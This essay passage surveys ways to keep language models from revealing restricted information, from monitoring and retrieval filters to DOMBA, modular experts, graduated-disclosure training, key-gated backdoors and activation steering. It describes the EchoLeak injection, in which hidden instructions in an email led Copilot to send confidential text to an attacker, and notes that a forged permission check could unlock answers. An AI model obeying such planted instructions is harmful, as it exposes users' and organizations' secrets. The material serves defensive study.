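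Mosaic theory also applies to a developer's records of users' questions. According to Just Security, Supreme Court Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported a version of the theory in opinions on surveillance. Following a car on one trip reveals little, but following it for a month may reveal the driver's religion, doctor and lover. A year of questions to a chatbot could reveal as much. A developer that stores these questions to stop users from assembling a secret could also use them to work out private facts about the users.

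The defenses differ in how much user data they must keep. An inventory of components can be a short row of ones and zeros, which reveals little about an innocent user. However, if the developer deletes the conversations behind it, a reviewer can't check whether an entry was correct. The monitor that groups requests must keep the text, because its second model reads earlier conversations from other accounts. If a student's debugging question resembles one step of an attack, the monitor could use her conversation as evidence about a stranger. Both kinds of record would have gaps for customers whose contracts exempt them from data retention.

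Isak and Dressman suggest that developers could go further and link one person's accounts by payment details, device or internet address. That would catch some attackers, but it would also link the accounts of a journalist who keeps her investigations separate from her private life. They also suggest that a similar record could show when a user is sliding into delusion or crisis over several weeks. That might save lives, but the company would then be using a system it built to catch criminals to monitor its customers' mental health.

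The case for cross-account monitoring is strongest where the assembled information could be used to kill a great many people and experts can identify its parts. For most other subjects, a developer would be reading many private conversations to prevent fairly little harm.

### When the model does the assembling

Ana and Ben combined the answers themselves. A model that can search the web can also combine information, by reading hundreds of public documents, picking out the few that matter and explaining how they fit together. Morland spent six months doing this, and the Livermore physicists spent nearly three years. Warren thought the courts should give weight to the expertise such work requires, and a capable model supplies some of that expertise to anyone who asks. It may also draw inferences from public facts, as Taylor did from his photograph. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model's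 weights would not prevent either, because the model can find its sources after it receives the request.

This is easier to control in one respect, because if the model delivers the finished whole in a single answer, an ordinary safeguard classifier can examine it without a long history or other people's conversations. But the developer has to prohibit the synthesis even though every source is public. OpenAI's exception for transforming hazardous text that the user supplies makes sense for translating one document, because translation adds little. A user who uploads 40 documents and asks how they fit together, however, may get something that was in none of them, so the exception should probably not cover that.

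A developer's policy also covers only that developer's models, so someone refused by one model can try another. The injunction against *The Progressive* had the same weakness, because it bound the magazine but not Chuck Hansen.

Governments have a harder problem, because they have long relied on unclassified facts being scattered. An official who left the fuel orders and hotel bookings unclassified assumed that no adversary was likely to find and connect them in time, and models make it more likely that one will. Mosaic theory therefore becomes more accurate, and agencies will have a better excuse for abusing it.

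Models also make the mosaic theory much easier to test. Before releasing a record, an agency could give a model the public material on a secure system, with and without the record, and see whether the record brings the model closer to a specific secret. If it does, a judge has evidence for withholding the record. If it doesn't, the agency should have to give a better reason than the possibility of a mosaic. A stronger model might still find the connection a year later.

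## Separate models for separate secrets: the Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

An agency must run a model on a secure system before giving the model secret records. The Pentagon already does this. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon also planned to let AI companies train models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder, models had been allowed to read such data but not to learn from it.

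The difference matters because software can delete a report from a model's context when a session ends, but not from its weights, which all of the model's users share.

### What the Pentagon proposed

According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the companies would train separate versions of their models in secure environments, for military use only. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearances to see it. The Pentagon wanted to begin with unclassified data to test how well the trained models performed.

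These conditions protect secrets from the companies, but they don't protect one compartment from another. MIT Technology Review reported a warning that a single model used across the department could give a secret to someone who is cleared but has no need to know it. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, made the same point to Fortune, saying that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window" (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). In his example, an analyst who works on Iraq asks for the real names of informants in Asia.

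The government's labeling rules lead to the same difficulty. Text that combines material from several compartments gets a label covering all of them. If the Pentagon applied that rule to model weights, only the very few people approved for every compartment could use a model trained on all of them. The Pentagon would have to exempt models from the rule or train separate models on different secrets.

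The Pentagon's announcements since March have concerned the use of models. On May 1 it said that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, would deploy their technology on its classified networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), does not mention training. The agreements cover networks that handle Secret and more sensitive data. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some companies were still settling the details. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had revealed almost nothing about the contracts and asked for their full text. None of her ten questions was about training on classified data.

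In September, James Mazol, a senior official, said that frontier models would spread to the Secret and Top Secret networks and into special access programs (Jon Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, DefenseScoop, 2026). About 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had already used its unclassified AI platform, so a shared model could have many users.

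Training on classified data would also make it harder for the Pentagon to change suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models after a contract dispute with the company. Emil Michael, the official in charge of research and engineering, called it a mistake to have relied on one model. If a model only reads classified files, the department can replace the model and leave the files where they are. If it had trained Claude on those files, it would have had to repeat the training with each new supplier, then guard or destroy the old weights.

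### Filtering documents before the model sees them

Most organizations that want an AI model to work with confidential files use retrieval. Staff load the files into a searchable library. When someone asks a question, software finds the most relevant passages and adds them to the model's context. The model answers from those passages.

The software enforces permissions by checking who is asking and searching only what that person may read. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) describes a version based on NATO's classification levels. Each user has one clearance and one or more roles, such as accounting, and the search skips any document that the user's clearance or roles don't cover.

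This works only if the filter runs before the model reads anything. If the system retrieved every document and told the model not to reveal some of them, secrecy would depend on the model following that instruction. When several people share an assistant in one conversation, it should retrieve only documents that all of them are allowed to read.

Permission-filtered retrieval is already common in government. German reported that, as of April 2026, 14,000 teams across 27 US agencies subscribed to Ask Sage, a platform where commercial models use a team's restricted data to answer questions without being trained on it.

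The filter can still have bugs. In February 2026 Microsoft confirmed that its office assistant, Copilot, had been summarizing emails with confidentiality labels that should have kept it from processing them. The labels and the policy were correct, but BleepingComputer reported that a coding error had kept the software from applying them in users' Sent and Drafts folders. Microsoft said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorized to see, so this was a much smaller failure than showing one employee's mail to another.

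A filter that works perfectly can also admit a document written by an attacker. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions, and when Copilot later retrieved the email, those instructions could make it send confidential text from its context to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. Checking permissions on each document would not have helped, because Copilot was allowed to read both the email and the confidential text.

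Retrieval also limits a model's usefulness, because the model learns nothing lasting from what it looks up. Someone who has spent 20 years listening to submarines knows more than a newcomer with the same files, and the Pentagon presumably hopes that training would give a model some of that expertise. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the choice to Fortune as "kind of a Catch-22", because giving a model enough information to do its job also means giving it too much.

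### One model for each set of permissions

An agency could avoid the problem by training a separate model for each group of people with the same access. A model that has never trained on documents from compartment B can't recite them, whatever the user types. Of all the designs that involve training, this is the closest to keeping papers in separate safes.

The number of models grows quickly, because *n* compartments allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of access. Eight compartments allow 256 combinations, and 20 allow more than a million. Updating the models is just as much of a problem, because each compartment appears in half of the possible combinations. With eight compartments, one new report might require the agency to update 128 models.

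Real organizations use far fewer combinations, such as the 21 labels in Sandhu's military example. An agency could afford 21 small models, though perhaps not 21 versions of a frontier model.

Each model would also have less data to learn from. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) point out in *DOMBA* that a model trained only on one department's emails writes emails poorly. They wanted a model that could learn general skills from all of an organization's documents without revealing the contents of the restricted ones.

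### Two models that must agree

Their 2024 method divides the documents into two partitions, keeping each access level wholly within one. The developer trains one model on each partition. When a user asks a question, both models assign probabilities to the next word, and the system makes a word likely only if both models do. The two models usually give similar probabilities for ordinary English. If only one was trained on documents about a secret operation, the other will give the operation's codename a low probability, so the system is unlikely to output it.

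The two models' probabilities need a common scale before the system can compare them. For each model, DOMBA divides the probability *p*(*w*) of a word *w* by *G*, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to every word in its vocabulary:

*r*(*w*) = *p*(*w*) ÷ *G*.

The combined score is the smaller of the two results,

*s*(*w*) = min(*r*₁(*w*), *r*₂(*w*)),

and the system rescales the scores so that they add up to one.

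Suppose the vocabulary has 1,001 words, including the codename "Heron". The first model was trained on text about the operation and gives Heron a probability of 90 percent, with the rest divided equally among the other words. The second was trained on text that never mentions the name and gives every word the same probability, about 0.1 percent. An ordinary average would give Heron 45 percent. DOMBA gives it about 0.1 percent, because the second model's low probability limits the result.

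Segal and colleagues prove a limit on how much the combined model can reveal. They define a word's exposure as its *r* in the combined model divided by its *r* in one of the two original models. For every word, and whichever original model is used for comparison,

exposure ≤ √*D*,

where *D* measures how much the two models disagree. To calculate it, take the larger of *r*₁ and *r*₂ for each word, divide it by the smaller, and find the geometric mean of the results over the whole vocabulary. No other way of combining the models can guarantee a lower limit against both. In the Heron example √*D* is about 1.009, so the combined model can favor the codename by at most 0.9 percent more than the model that has never seen it.

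A user also needs a model trained on the documents they are allowed to read. For each access level, the developer therefore takes the model that hasn't seen those documents and briefly trains it on them. Both models then support what that user may know. Each adjustment takes little storage because it is only a small addition to the original weights.

Segal and colleagues tested this on recipes and film reviews, because organizations don't publish their restricted files. Each of ten types of dish, or each of 50 films, served as an access level. They measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 20 is roughly as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better. These are the results on documents the user was allowed to read:

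| Design | Recipes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One model per access level | 27.9 | 54.2 |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 |
| One unprotected model trained on everything | 15.6 | 41.6 |

DOMBA recovered most of the usefulness that separate models lost, and it kept secrets much better than the unprotected model. In tests, an attacker tried to distinguish a real secret, such as the name of a film's actor, from a decoy. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On film reviews, the attacker scored 0.83 against the unprotected model and 0.62 against DOMBA. Someone protecting informants would still want the score to be 0.5.

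The limit also applies to one word at a time, and exposures multiply along a phrase. In the tests, exposure never exceeded 4.69, whereas with an ordinary average it reached 13 billion. But at 4.69 per word, a three-word secret could in the worst case become about 100 times likelier. That increase may not matter if the phrase began with a chance of one in a trillion, but it matters more if an attacker already has a short list of likely phrases.

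DOMBA's most serious weakness is its assumption that the two partitions share no secrets. If both models were trained on an informant's name, both will give it a high probability, and DOMBA will reveal it to a user who shouldn't see it. The developer must therefore put access levels that share a secret in the same partition. If level A shares a secret with B, and B shares another with C, all three must go in the same partition. Segal and colleagues expect that most organizations can still divide their access levels this way because their documents cover diverse subjects, but they did not test this.

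Intelligence agencies may be an exception. Before the September 11 attacks, the CIA, the NSA and the FBI all held information connected to Khalid al Mihdhar. When several agencies watch the same people, their records will have many links like this, which could leave almost everything in one partition. An agency could look for the links before training, but whoever did so would need access to all the compartments.

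Segal and colleagues also left the case of users with several access levels for later work, although such users are common in a compartmented system. Their base model dated from 2018 and had only 117 million parameters. Their proof doesn't depend on the model's size, but the test results might. DOMBA also has to run two models for every answer, which could be expensive with frontier models.

### Leaving dangerous material out

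If a developer wants no user to have access to certain information, it can remove the relevant documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. These models performed as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on the unfiltered data.

They then tried to teach the missing material back to the models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about biological threats. Methods that suppress knowledge after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since a thief or a hobbyist can remove a model's refusals but would have to find any missing knowledge and teach it to the model.

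Filtering a subject out of the training data may work better for larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing individual words and fragments did less damage to neighboring subjects than removing whole documents. The largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as ordinary models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and the gap grew with model size. But medicine is a broad subject. To keep a model from learning one short recipe, a developer has to find every copy of it, because a single missed page may be enough to teach it.

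Unlike compartments, filtering keeps the information from everyone, so a vaccine researcher whom the developer has vetted gets the same model as a stranger. The developer could train a second, unfiltered model for vetted users, but it would have to pay for much of the training twice.

The protection also covers only the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the context, for example through a search tool.

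### Parts that can be removed

A developer can try to confine knowledge of a subject to one part of a single model instead of training a second model. The developer then gives vetted users the whole model and deletes that part from everyone else's copy.

Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind in *Beyond Data Filtering*. During training, text labeled as biology could change only a reserved group of weights, which the researchers then deleted. They trained a small model on English Wikipedia and compared the method with ordinary filtering when some of the labels were wrong. Their method removed more biology for the same loss of other knowledge. An unlabeled biology article tended to affect mostly the reserved weights, because the model was already using them for biology. With filtering, the same article would have changed weights throughout the model.

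The lost knowledge could still be restored after the restricted part was deleted, but this took seven times as many training steps as restoring it after a common method of suppressing knowledge in a finished model. That is useful against a thief, but it doesn't prove that the remaining weights contain no biology. The public and restricted parts trained side by side, and some knowledge may have leaked from one to the other.

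The separation is cleaner if each part trains alone. *FlexOlmo* (2025), from Shi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, starts with a model trained on public data. Each owner of private data then trains a module, called an expert, on that data without sharing it with the other owners. Whoever runs the model can include or leave out each expert without retraining. In models of up to 37 billion parameters, combining the experts improved average performance by 41 percent over the public model.

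Modules like these could greatly reduce the training that compartments require. An agency would need one module per compartment instead of one model for each combination of compartments a user might have access to, so eight compartments would require eight modules instead of 256 models. When a report arrived in compartment A, only that compartment's module would need an update. Özgür and Uygun propose something similar, with an expert for every combination of role and level. Their example has four roles and five levels, including unclassified, which makes 20 experts. The software gives experts outside the user's permissions a weight of zero, so they contribute nothing to the answer. Özgür and Uygun did not build or test the system.

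A module that never runs can't reveal its training data, so the guarantee is almost as good as with separate models, provided that the shared parts, including the router that chooses among experts, learn nothing from restricted documents. Users with access to several compartments might also miss connections between them. A person who has read reports from A and B can notice that they describe the same ship, but two modules trained separately on those reports may each contain half of the information without linking it.

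### What a model can work out anyway

None of these designs prevents a model from inferring what its developer left out. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Connecting the Dots* by training a model on the distances between known cities and one labelled only "City 50337". When asked about it afterwards, the model could identify the city as Paris. Removing every document that contained the word "Paris" from the training data would not have prevented this. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns, but the models tested are now old.

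The danger depends on the kind of secret. Nobody can deduce an informant's name from general knowledge, because the name could be anything. They would need clues, such as travel records or the wording of a report, and an agency can at least try to keep those clues in the same compartment. The workings of a weapon, however, follow from physics. Livermore's young physicists needed only public literature, and leaving the classified reports out of a model's training would still leave the physics in.

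Separation therefore works best for arbitrary facts, which make up much of what intelligence agencies protect. It works less well for hazardous know-how, which AI developers worry about most. An agency can measure this weakness by asking a model for specific secrets from a compartment closed to it, and should repeat the test each time it adopts a more capable model.

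## Training one model to answer according to the user's role

Separate models and permission-filtered searches protect a secret by keeping it away from the model. But then the model can't use a restricted document even to write a harmless answer. Suppose an intern asks whether the company did well last year. "Yes, it made a profit" may be fine to share, but the model has to read the confidential accounts to find that out.

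In *Contextual Candour*, Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) trained models for what they call graduated disclosure. The model reads the whole record, receives the user's role from software, and must answer with as much detail as that role allows. For example, an intern learns that the company was profitable, while an executive gets the revenue figure of $42.5 million. The experiment assumes that the role is already authenticated, so it does not test how well identity checks like those for vetted cyber models would work.

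### Records in layers

The researchers used two sets of records. They built the first, GRADIENT, from 100 invented company records on subjects such as hiring, finance and new products. Each record has eight layers of increasing sensitivity. In the record for a mobile app called Project Atlas, layer 1 gives the title and purpose, layer 3 gives the $6.7 million development cost, and layer 7 gives a plan to poach two or three key engineers. The second set, MEDINOTE, has 2,114 clinical records in six layers, from the patient's identity to the treatment plan.

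| Records | Role | Layers the role may receive |
|---|---|---|
| GRADIENT | Intern | 1 |
| GRADIENT | Business analyst | 1–3 |
| GRADIENT | Department manager | 1–6 |
| GRADIENT | Executive | 1–8 |
| MEDINOTE | Administrative staff | 1–2 |
| MEDINOTE | Clinical support staff | 1–4 |
| MEDINOTE | Nurses and doctors | 1–6 |

The model receives each record as ordinary prose, with the layers mixed and unlabeled. The record lacks the paragraph markings of a classified document, so the model must infer which layer each sentence belongs to.

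### How the training scores an answer

Srivastav and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to the same question, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes answers that score above average more likely. A second language model does most of the rating. It estimates how much of each answer has low, medium or high sensitivity, and software converts the estimate into a share for each layer.

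One part of the score, the routing reward, depends on how much of the answer comes from layers the user may receive:

R = α*M*(authorized) − β*M*(unauthorized).

Each *M* is a share of the answer, and α and β are weights. With illustrative weights of α = 2 and β = 1, an answer with 70 percent of its content in permitted layers scores

R = 2 × 0.7 − 1 × 0.3 = 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1.

The experiment's own weights were 2 and 1.2, which give 1.04. A fixed rule against forbidden material would treat the same answer quite differently:

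| Share of the answer in permitted layers | Routing reward (α = 2, β = 1) | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | Allow |
| 70% | 1.1 | Block |
| 40% | 0.2 | Block |
| 0% | −1.0 | Block |

Suppose the model's four answers score 1.1, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4, for an average of 0.35. Training makes the first answer more likely, even though 30 percent of it is forbidden, because it scores higher than the others. Over thousands of questions, this reduces the forbidden material in the model's answers, but it doesn't add software that checks each answer and can block it. After training, nobody computes the reward, and the user gets whatever the model writes.

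Setting α above β does not affect the comparison, although the researchers did it to encourage proper disclosure more than they punished excess. The two shares add up to one, so the reward equals (α + β)*M*(authorized) − β, and the last term is the same for all four answers. Setting α to 1 and β to 2 would put the answers in the same order, with the same gaps between them.

The routing reward is also too coarse to protect some layers. The scoring system groups layers 1 and 2 of the company records into one band and splits the band's share equally between them. An intern may receive only layer 1, but an answer drawn entirely from layer 1 and one drawn entirely from layer 2 both count as half unauthorized.

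A separate leak penalty catches particular facts. For each forbidden fact in the record, the second language model decides whether the answer discloses it exactly, in a paraphrase or approximately. The penalty for a disclosed fact is

P = −3(0.85*c* + 0.15*m*),

where *c* is the judge's confidence, from 0 to 1, and *m* is 1 for an exact leak, 0.9 for a paraphrase and 0.6 for an approximation. If the judge is certain, an exact leak costs 3 points and "around forty million dollars" costs 2.82, so the model gains little by rounding. One such leak would take the 70-percent answer from 1.1 to about −1.9. That is a heavy penalty, but it is still a number that the training adds to other numbers.

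Some of those other numbers reward detail. For example, an answer to an executive should contain at least 12 figures and 150 words, while an answer to an intern should contain no more than four figures. When the researchers removed the whole disclosure reward and kept the leak penalty, the model gave every role much the same answer, 50 to 60 words long. When they removed the leak penalty instead, leaks rose from 6 to 31 percent.

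### How often the models got it right

The study counts an answer as appropriate disclosure if it is correct and reveals nothing that the user's role may not receive. A vague answer is correct if it is consistent with the record, and a refusal is correct when the question requires one. The trained models met this standard on 53 to 90 percent of questions, compared with 7 to 51 percent for four simpler methods applied to the same models.

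| Records and model | Leaked | Correct | Appropriate | Best simpler method, appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADIENT, Qwen | 6.3% | 96.4% | 90.3% | 48.5% |
| GRADIENT, Llama | 14.8% | 95.0% | 81.8% | 50.8% |
| GRADIENT, Gemma | 16.6% | 93.7% | 78.1% | 42.8% |
| MEDINOTE, Qwen | 9.7% | 94.6% | 85.9% | 40.6% |
| MEDINOTE, Llama | 38.4% | 85.8% | 53.1% | 43.0% |
| MEDINOTE, Gemma | 27.2% | 92.5% | 67.7% | 39.3% |

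The simplest alternative was to describe the policy in the model's instructions, which left leaks in 43 to 58 percent of answers. Another added a gate, a classifier that either refused a question or passed it to an ordinary model. Nothing limited the detail in answers to the questions it passed, so 50 to 63 percent of answers leaked. A third method trained the model to imitate sample answers, but these were all full answers or refusals, with nothing in between. Giving that model written instructions as well produced the 7 percent result, mostly because its answers began to contradict the records.

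These comparisons overstate the new method's advantage because all three models are small. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model from late 2025, answered 79 percent of the company questions and 70 percent of the medical questions appropriately with only written instructions. It outscored two of the three trained models on the medical questions. The trained Qwen model did better than GPT-5.1 on both sets, and its training took only 24 to 30 hours on a single processor. But an organization that already uses a frontier model should expect a smaller improvement than the table shows.

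Leaks also fell, from 47 to 10 percent, when GPT-5.1 edited the untrained Qwen model's answers to the company questions. This method requires running a second model on every answer.

### What the averages leave out

Executives ask a quarter of the company questions, and they may receive everything, so there is almost nothing to leak to them. Without their questions, Qwen's leak rate rises from 6.3 percent to about 8.4 percent. In the medical records, nurses and doctors ask a third of the questions. Without those, the leak rate would be about 15 percent for Qwen and 58 percent for Llama.

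Most of Qwen's remaining medical leaks were approximations, and only 5 percent were exact. An approximation can still reveal sensitive information. In one of the study's examples, an attendant asks about a patient's test results. The model refuses to share them, then mentions that one test was for a possible brain tumor.

The opposite failure is an answer with no useful information. When an intern asked about the next steps in a hiring plan, the model replied that the HR team was working on it and suggested asking a mentor, which counts as a correct answer. To check whether the model was avoiding leaks by giving empty answers, the researchers had GPT-5.1 compare its answers with those of the simpler methods in cases where neither had leaked. GPT-5.1 preferred the trained model's answer 48 to 63 percent of the time, so the new method's answers were at least no emptier than the others in those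 cases.

Language models also judged whether answers leaked information. Three people checked 30 of the answers and agreed with the judge on 29, and a judge model from another company gave Qwen a similar leak rate of 4.5 percent. Both results are reassuring, though 30 answers is a small sample.

A more serious gap is that a user may be able to infer restricted facts from permitted ones. The researchers generated the facts in each company record so that nobody could deduce a higher layer from a lower one, which makes leaks easier to count. But real records contain many facts that allow such deductions. The leak penalty applies only when an answer discloses a fact on a list, so it would miss an answer that merely let the user deduce one.

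The roles are also simpler than compartments, because each role may receive everything the role below it receives, plus more. An official with access only to compartment A and a colleague with access only to compartment B can't be ranked this way, and the study didn't test whether the training works for them. Changing what a role may receive would probably require more training, whereas an administrator can change a permission on a file in seconds.

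### A secret key

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, had earlier tried to control access to knowledge in a model's weights with something like a password. They trained a model to prefer a full answer when its instructions contained a secret key, a string of ten random tokens, and a refusal when they didn't. Security researchers call a hidden trigger like this a backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but here the developer plants one and gives the key to authorized users.

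Liu and colleagues tested this on medical questions from an online forum and on facts about fictional authors. They scored the models out of 100 on F1, a measure that accounts for both wrong refusals and wrong answers. The models scored between 99.8 and 100 on the medical questions and between 97 and 99 on the fictional authors. The second result is less impressive because few of the test questions required a refusal, so even an unprotected model scored 95.

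Guessing the key is practically impossible, and the models refused every wrong key the researchers tried. The greater danger is that an authorized user shares it, as a contractor reportedly did with credentials for Mythos. The developer can't simply issue a new key, because the model learned the old one in training. There are also only two levels of access, so a nurse and a surgeon with the same key would get the same answers.

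### Checking permission first

In *Chain-of-Authorization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write out an access check before each answer. The model first states which permission the request requires, then which permissions the user has, then whether they match. It answers only if they do. The training examples included users with the right permission, the wrong one or none.

The researchers tested three small models on five sets of tasks, including questions about biological and chemical hazards, passages from documents, and commands to a phone. The models refused nearly 100 percent of unauthorized requests. For authorized users, they were usually almost as accurate as models with ordinary training, although one scored ten percentage points lower on a test of academic subjects.

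The smallest model revealed answers to 6.5 percent of the hazard questions from users with no permissions, and to 9.1 percent when the request also imposed an unusual writing style. The two larger models almost never revealed them.

Li and colleagues also tested a version of SudoLM on the same questions. When the user had permission for the wrong subject, it revealed the answer 79 to 100 percent of the time, even without an attack. Liu and colleagues designed SudoLM for a single key, so this result mostly confirms that the method doesn't extend well to several kinds of permission.

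In another test, the researchers inserted a false finding that the user lacked permission, and the model refused every time. This shows that the written check influences the answer. An attacker who inserted a false finding that the user had permission might therefore get an answer the model should have refused.

Ordinary software can compare the permissions exactly, as Bell and LaPadula showed in the 1970s. The language model adds a judgment about which permission an unlabeled question requires, so a developer could use the model only for that and leave the comparison to a program. The method also allows only an answer or a refusal, so the intern who asked about profits would get only a refusal.

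### Steering the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the same question produces noticeably different activations depending on the permissions that accompany it. They averaged the activations for each permission to get an "anchor", the model's typical internal state for users with that permission.

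When a question arrives, software measures how far the model's activations are from the user's anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software changes the activations from *h* to

*h* + 0.6(*a* − *h*) − 0.02 Σ(*b* − *h*),

where *a* is the user's anchor and the sum covers each forbidden anchor *b*. If an activation were a single number, with *h* = 4, *a* = 10 and one forbidden anchor at 2, the new value would be 4 + 3.6 + 0.04 = 7.64. Most of the change comes from the pull toward the permitted anchor. The weights stay the same, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the model.

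Zhang and colleagues tested this training on 11,000 questions from five departments of an invented company, including finance, legal and sales. None of these departments outranks the others, so they are closer to compartments than the hierarchy of roles from intern to executive is. The violation rate was 0.5 to 0.9 percent with training and 1.8 to 3.3 percent with written instructions. Attackers who posed as someone from another department succeeded 8 to 10 percent of the time against a trained model and about 30 percent of the time against written instructions.

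This method's violation rate measures how often restricted terms appear in the answers, so it could miss a paraphrase, and even a model with no access rules scored below 5 percent. The rate therefore doesn't show that the method leaks a tenth as much as graduated disclosure. The researchers also warn that the method may struggle when a question combines several departments' information, and that it doesn't track what a user learns over a long conversation.

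*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later method from an overlapping team, trains a small adjustment to the model's activations for each permission. The team tested it on about 16,000 documents from a medical system, with four roles and four levels of access for each. With the better of two versions, one model leaked restricted information in none of its answers and another in 2.5 percent. The same models leaked it in 9 and 42 percent of answers when given only written instructions. The paper offers no formal guarantee and recommends the method as an addition to existing access controls.

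### How far the model resembles a cleared official

These models are trained to do something officials already do. For example, a diplomat who has read a secret report can still give a journalist a useful answer that leaves the secret out. Graduated disclosure gives a program this task, which the rule against writing down left to people.

The model most resembles the diplomat in its finished answers, since both know more than they share. But the diplomat has some idea why the report is secret. If answering a journalist's new question would expose an informant, she may see the danger even though no guide mentions it. The model learned from lists of forbidden facts. It may generalize from them, but the study gives little reason to expect it to notice a revealing connection that nobody listed.

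She can also stop and ask a colleague, whereas the model has to answer at once, and training affects only how likely it is to give a particular answer. If a thousand people ask it the same question in slightly different ways, it gives a thousand answers, and a single mistake may be enough to reveal restricted information.

Models, like people, can also reveal information about a secret unintentionally. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models refuse to state a secret in their context, but their answers to unrelated requests still carry information about it.

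Researchers can measure how often the model leaks, which is an advantage over relying on people. Nobody can ask a diplomat 10,000 questions and count the leaks, so it isn't certain that people do better than 6 percent. An organization using the model can at least know the risk before deciding what to let it read.

### How many mistakes are acceptable

Suppose an appropriate answer does an amount of good *B*, a leak does an amount of harm *H*, and the model leaks with probability *p*. If every other answer is useful, the model does more good than harm when

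*p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

If a leak is 99 times as harmful as a good answer is useful, the leak rate must be below 1 percent for the benefits to outweigh the harm. Qwen's leak rate for company staff with restricted roles was about 8.4 percent, and at that rate a leak can be at most about 11 times as harmful as a good answer is useful.

That could be acceptable for a project's running costs. An analyst who learns that servers cost $351,000 a year has gained little, and the company can ask her to keep it to herself. A planned takeover is different, because one leak could move the share price, and the company has many interns who might ask. For an informant's name, none of the rates in these experiments is close to acceptable. An agency should keep the name out of the model's context, however the model was trained.

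Medical records fall somewhere in between. US health privacy rules accept that a visitor may overhear two doctors or glimpse a name on a sign-in sheet. According to *Incidental Uses and Disclosures*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, hospitals don't have to eliminate all such risk if they have reasonable safeguards and limit information to the minimum necessary. A hospital would have trouble arguing that a model with Llama's 58 percent leak rate meets those conditions. Even at Qwen's 15 percent, 1,000 questions a day from receptionists and attendants would produce about 150 leaks, if the questions were like those in the test.

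The acceptable rate also depends on how often people can try. If each attempt has a 6 percent chance of causing a leak, ten independent attempts have a 46 percent chance of causing at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that protects a fact once will probably protect it again, but a determined user can look for a question that works. Leaks also build up when nobody is trying to cause them. *It Takes Two* (2026) tracked the share of personal details that an assistant had revealed in the wrong setting at least once over a series of tasks. After 48 tasks, an untrained model had leaked about 26 percent of the details, a model trained with an earlier method about 21 percent, and one trained with the paper's new method less than 5 percent.

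Whether a model trained this way is an improvement also depends on what it replaces. *CI-Work* (2026) tested nine models on office tasks and found that they broke the company's norms about who should learn what in 16 to 51 percent of cases. Some of those models are now old. But if a company already lets a general-purpose assistant read files with different access restrictions, a trained model that leaks 6 percent of the time is probably an improvement. If staff currently search only the files they have permission to open, the same model would introduce a new risk.

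The training could reflect these differences better. In Srivastav and colleagues' experiment, the penalty for leaking a server bill is the same as for leaking a secret takeover, apart from a small extra penalty for leaking personal data in the company records. Governments at least classify information by how much damage its release would do, and a developer could set the penalty in the same way.

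It would still have to show that the model met the stricter limit. To be 95 percent confident that a model leaks less than once in 10,000 answers, a tester needs about 30,000 answers in a row without a leak. The company test had 10,000 questions, and the best model leaked on more than 600 of them.
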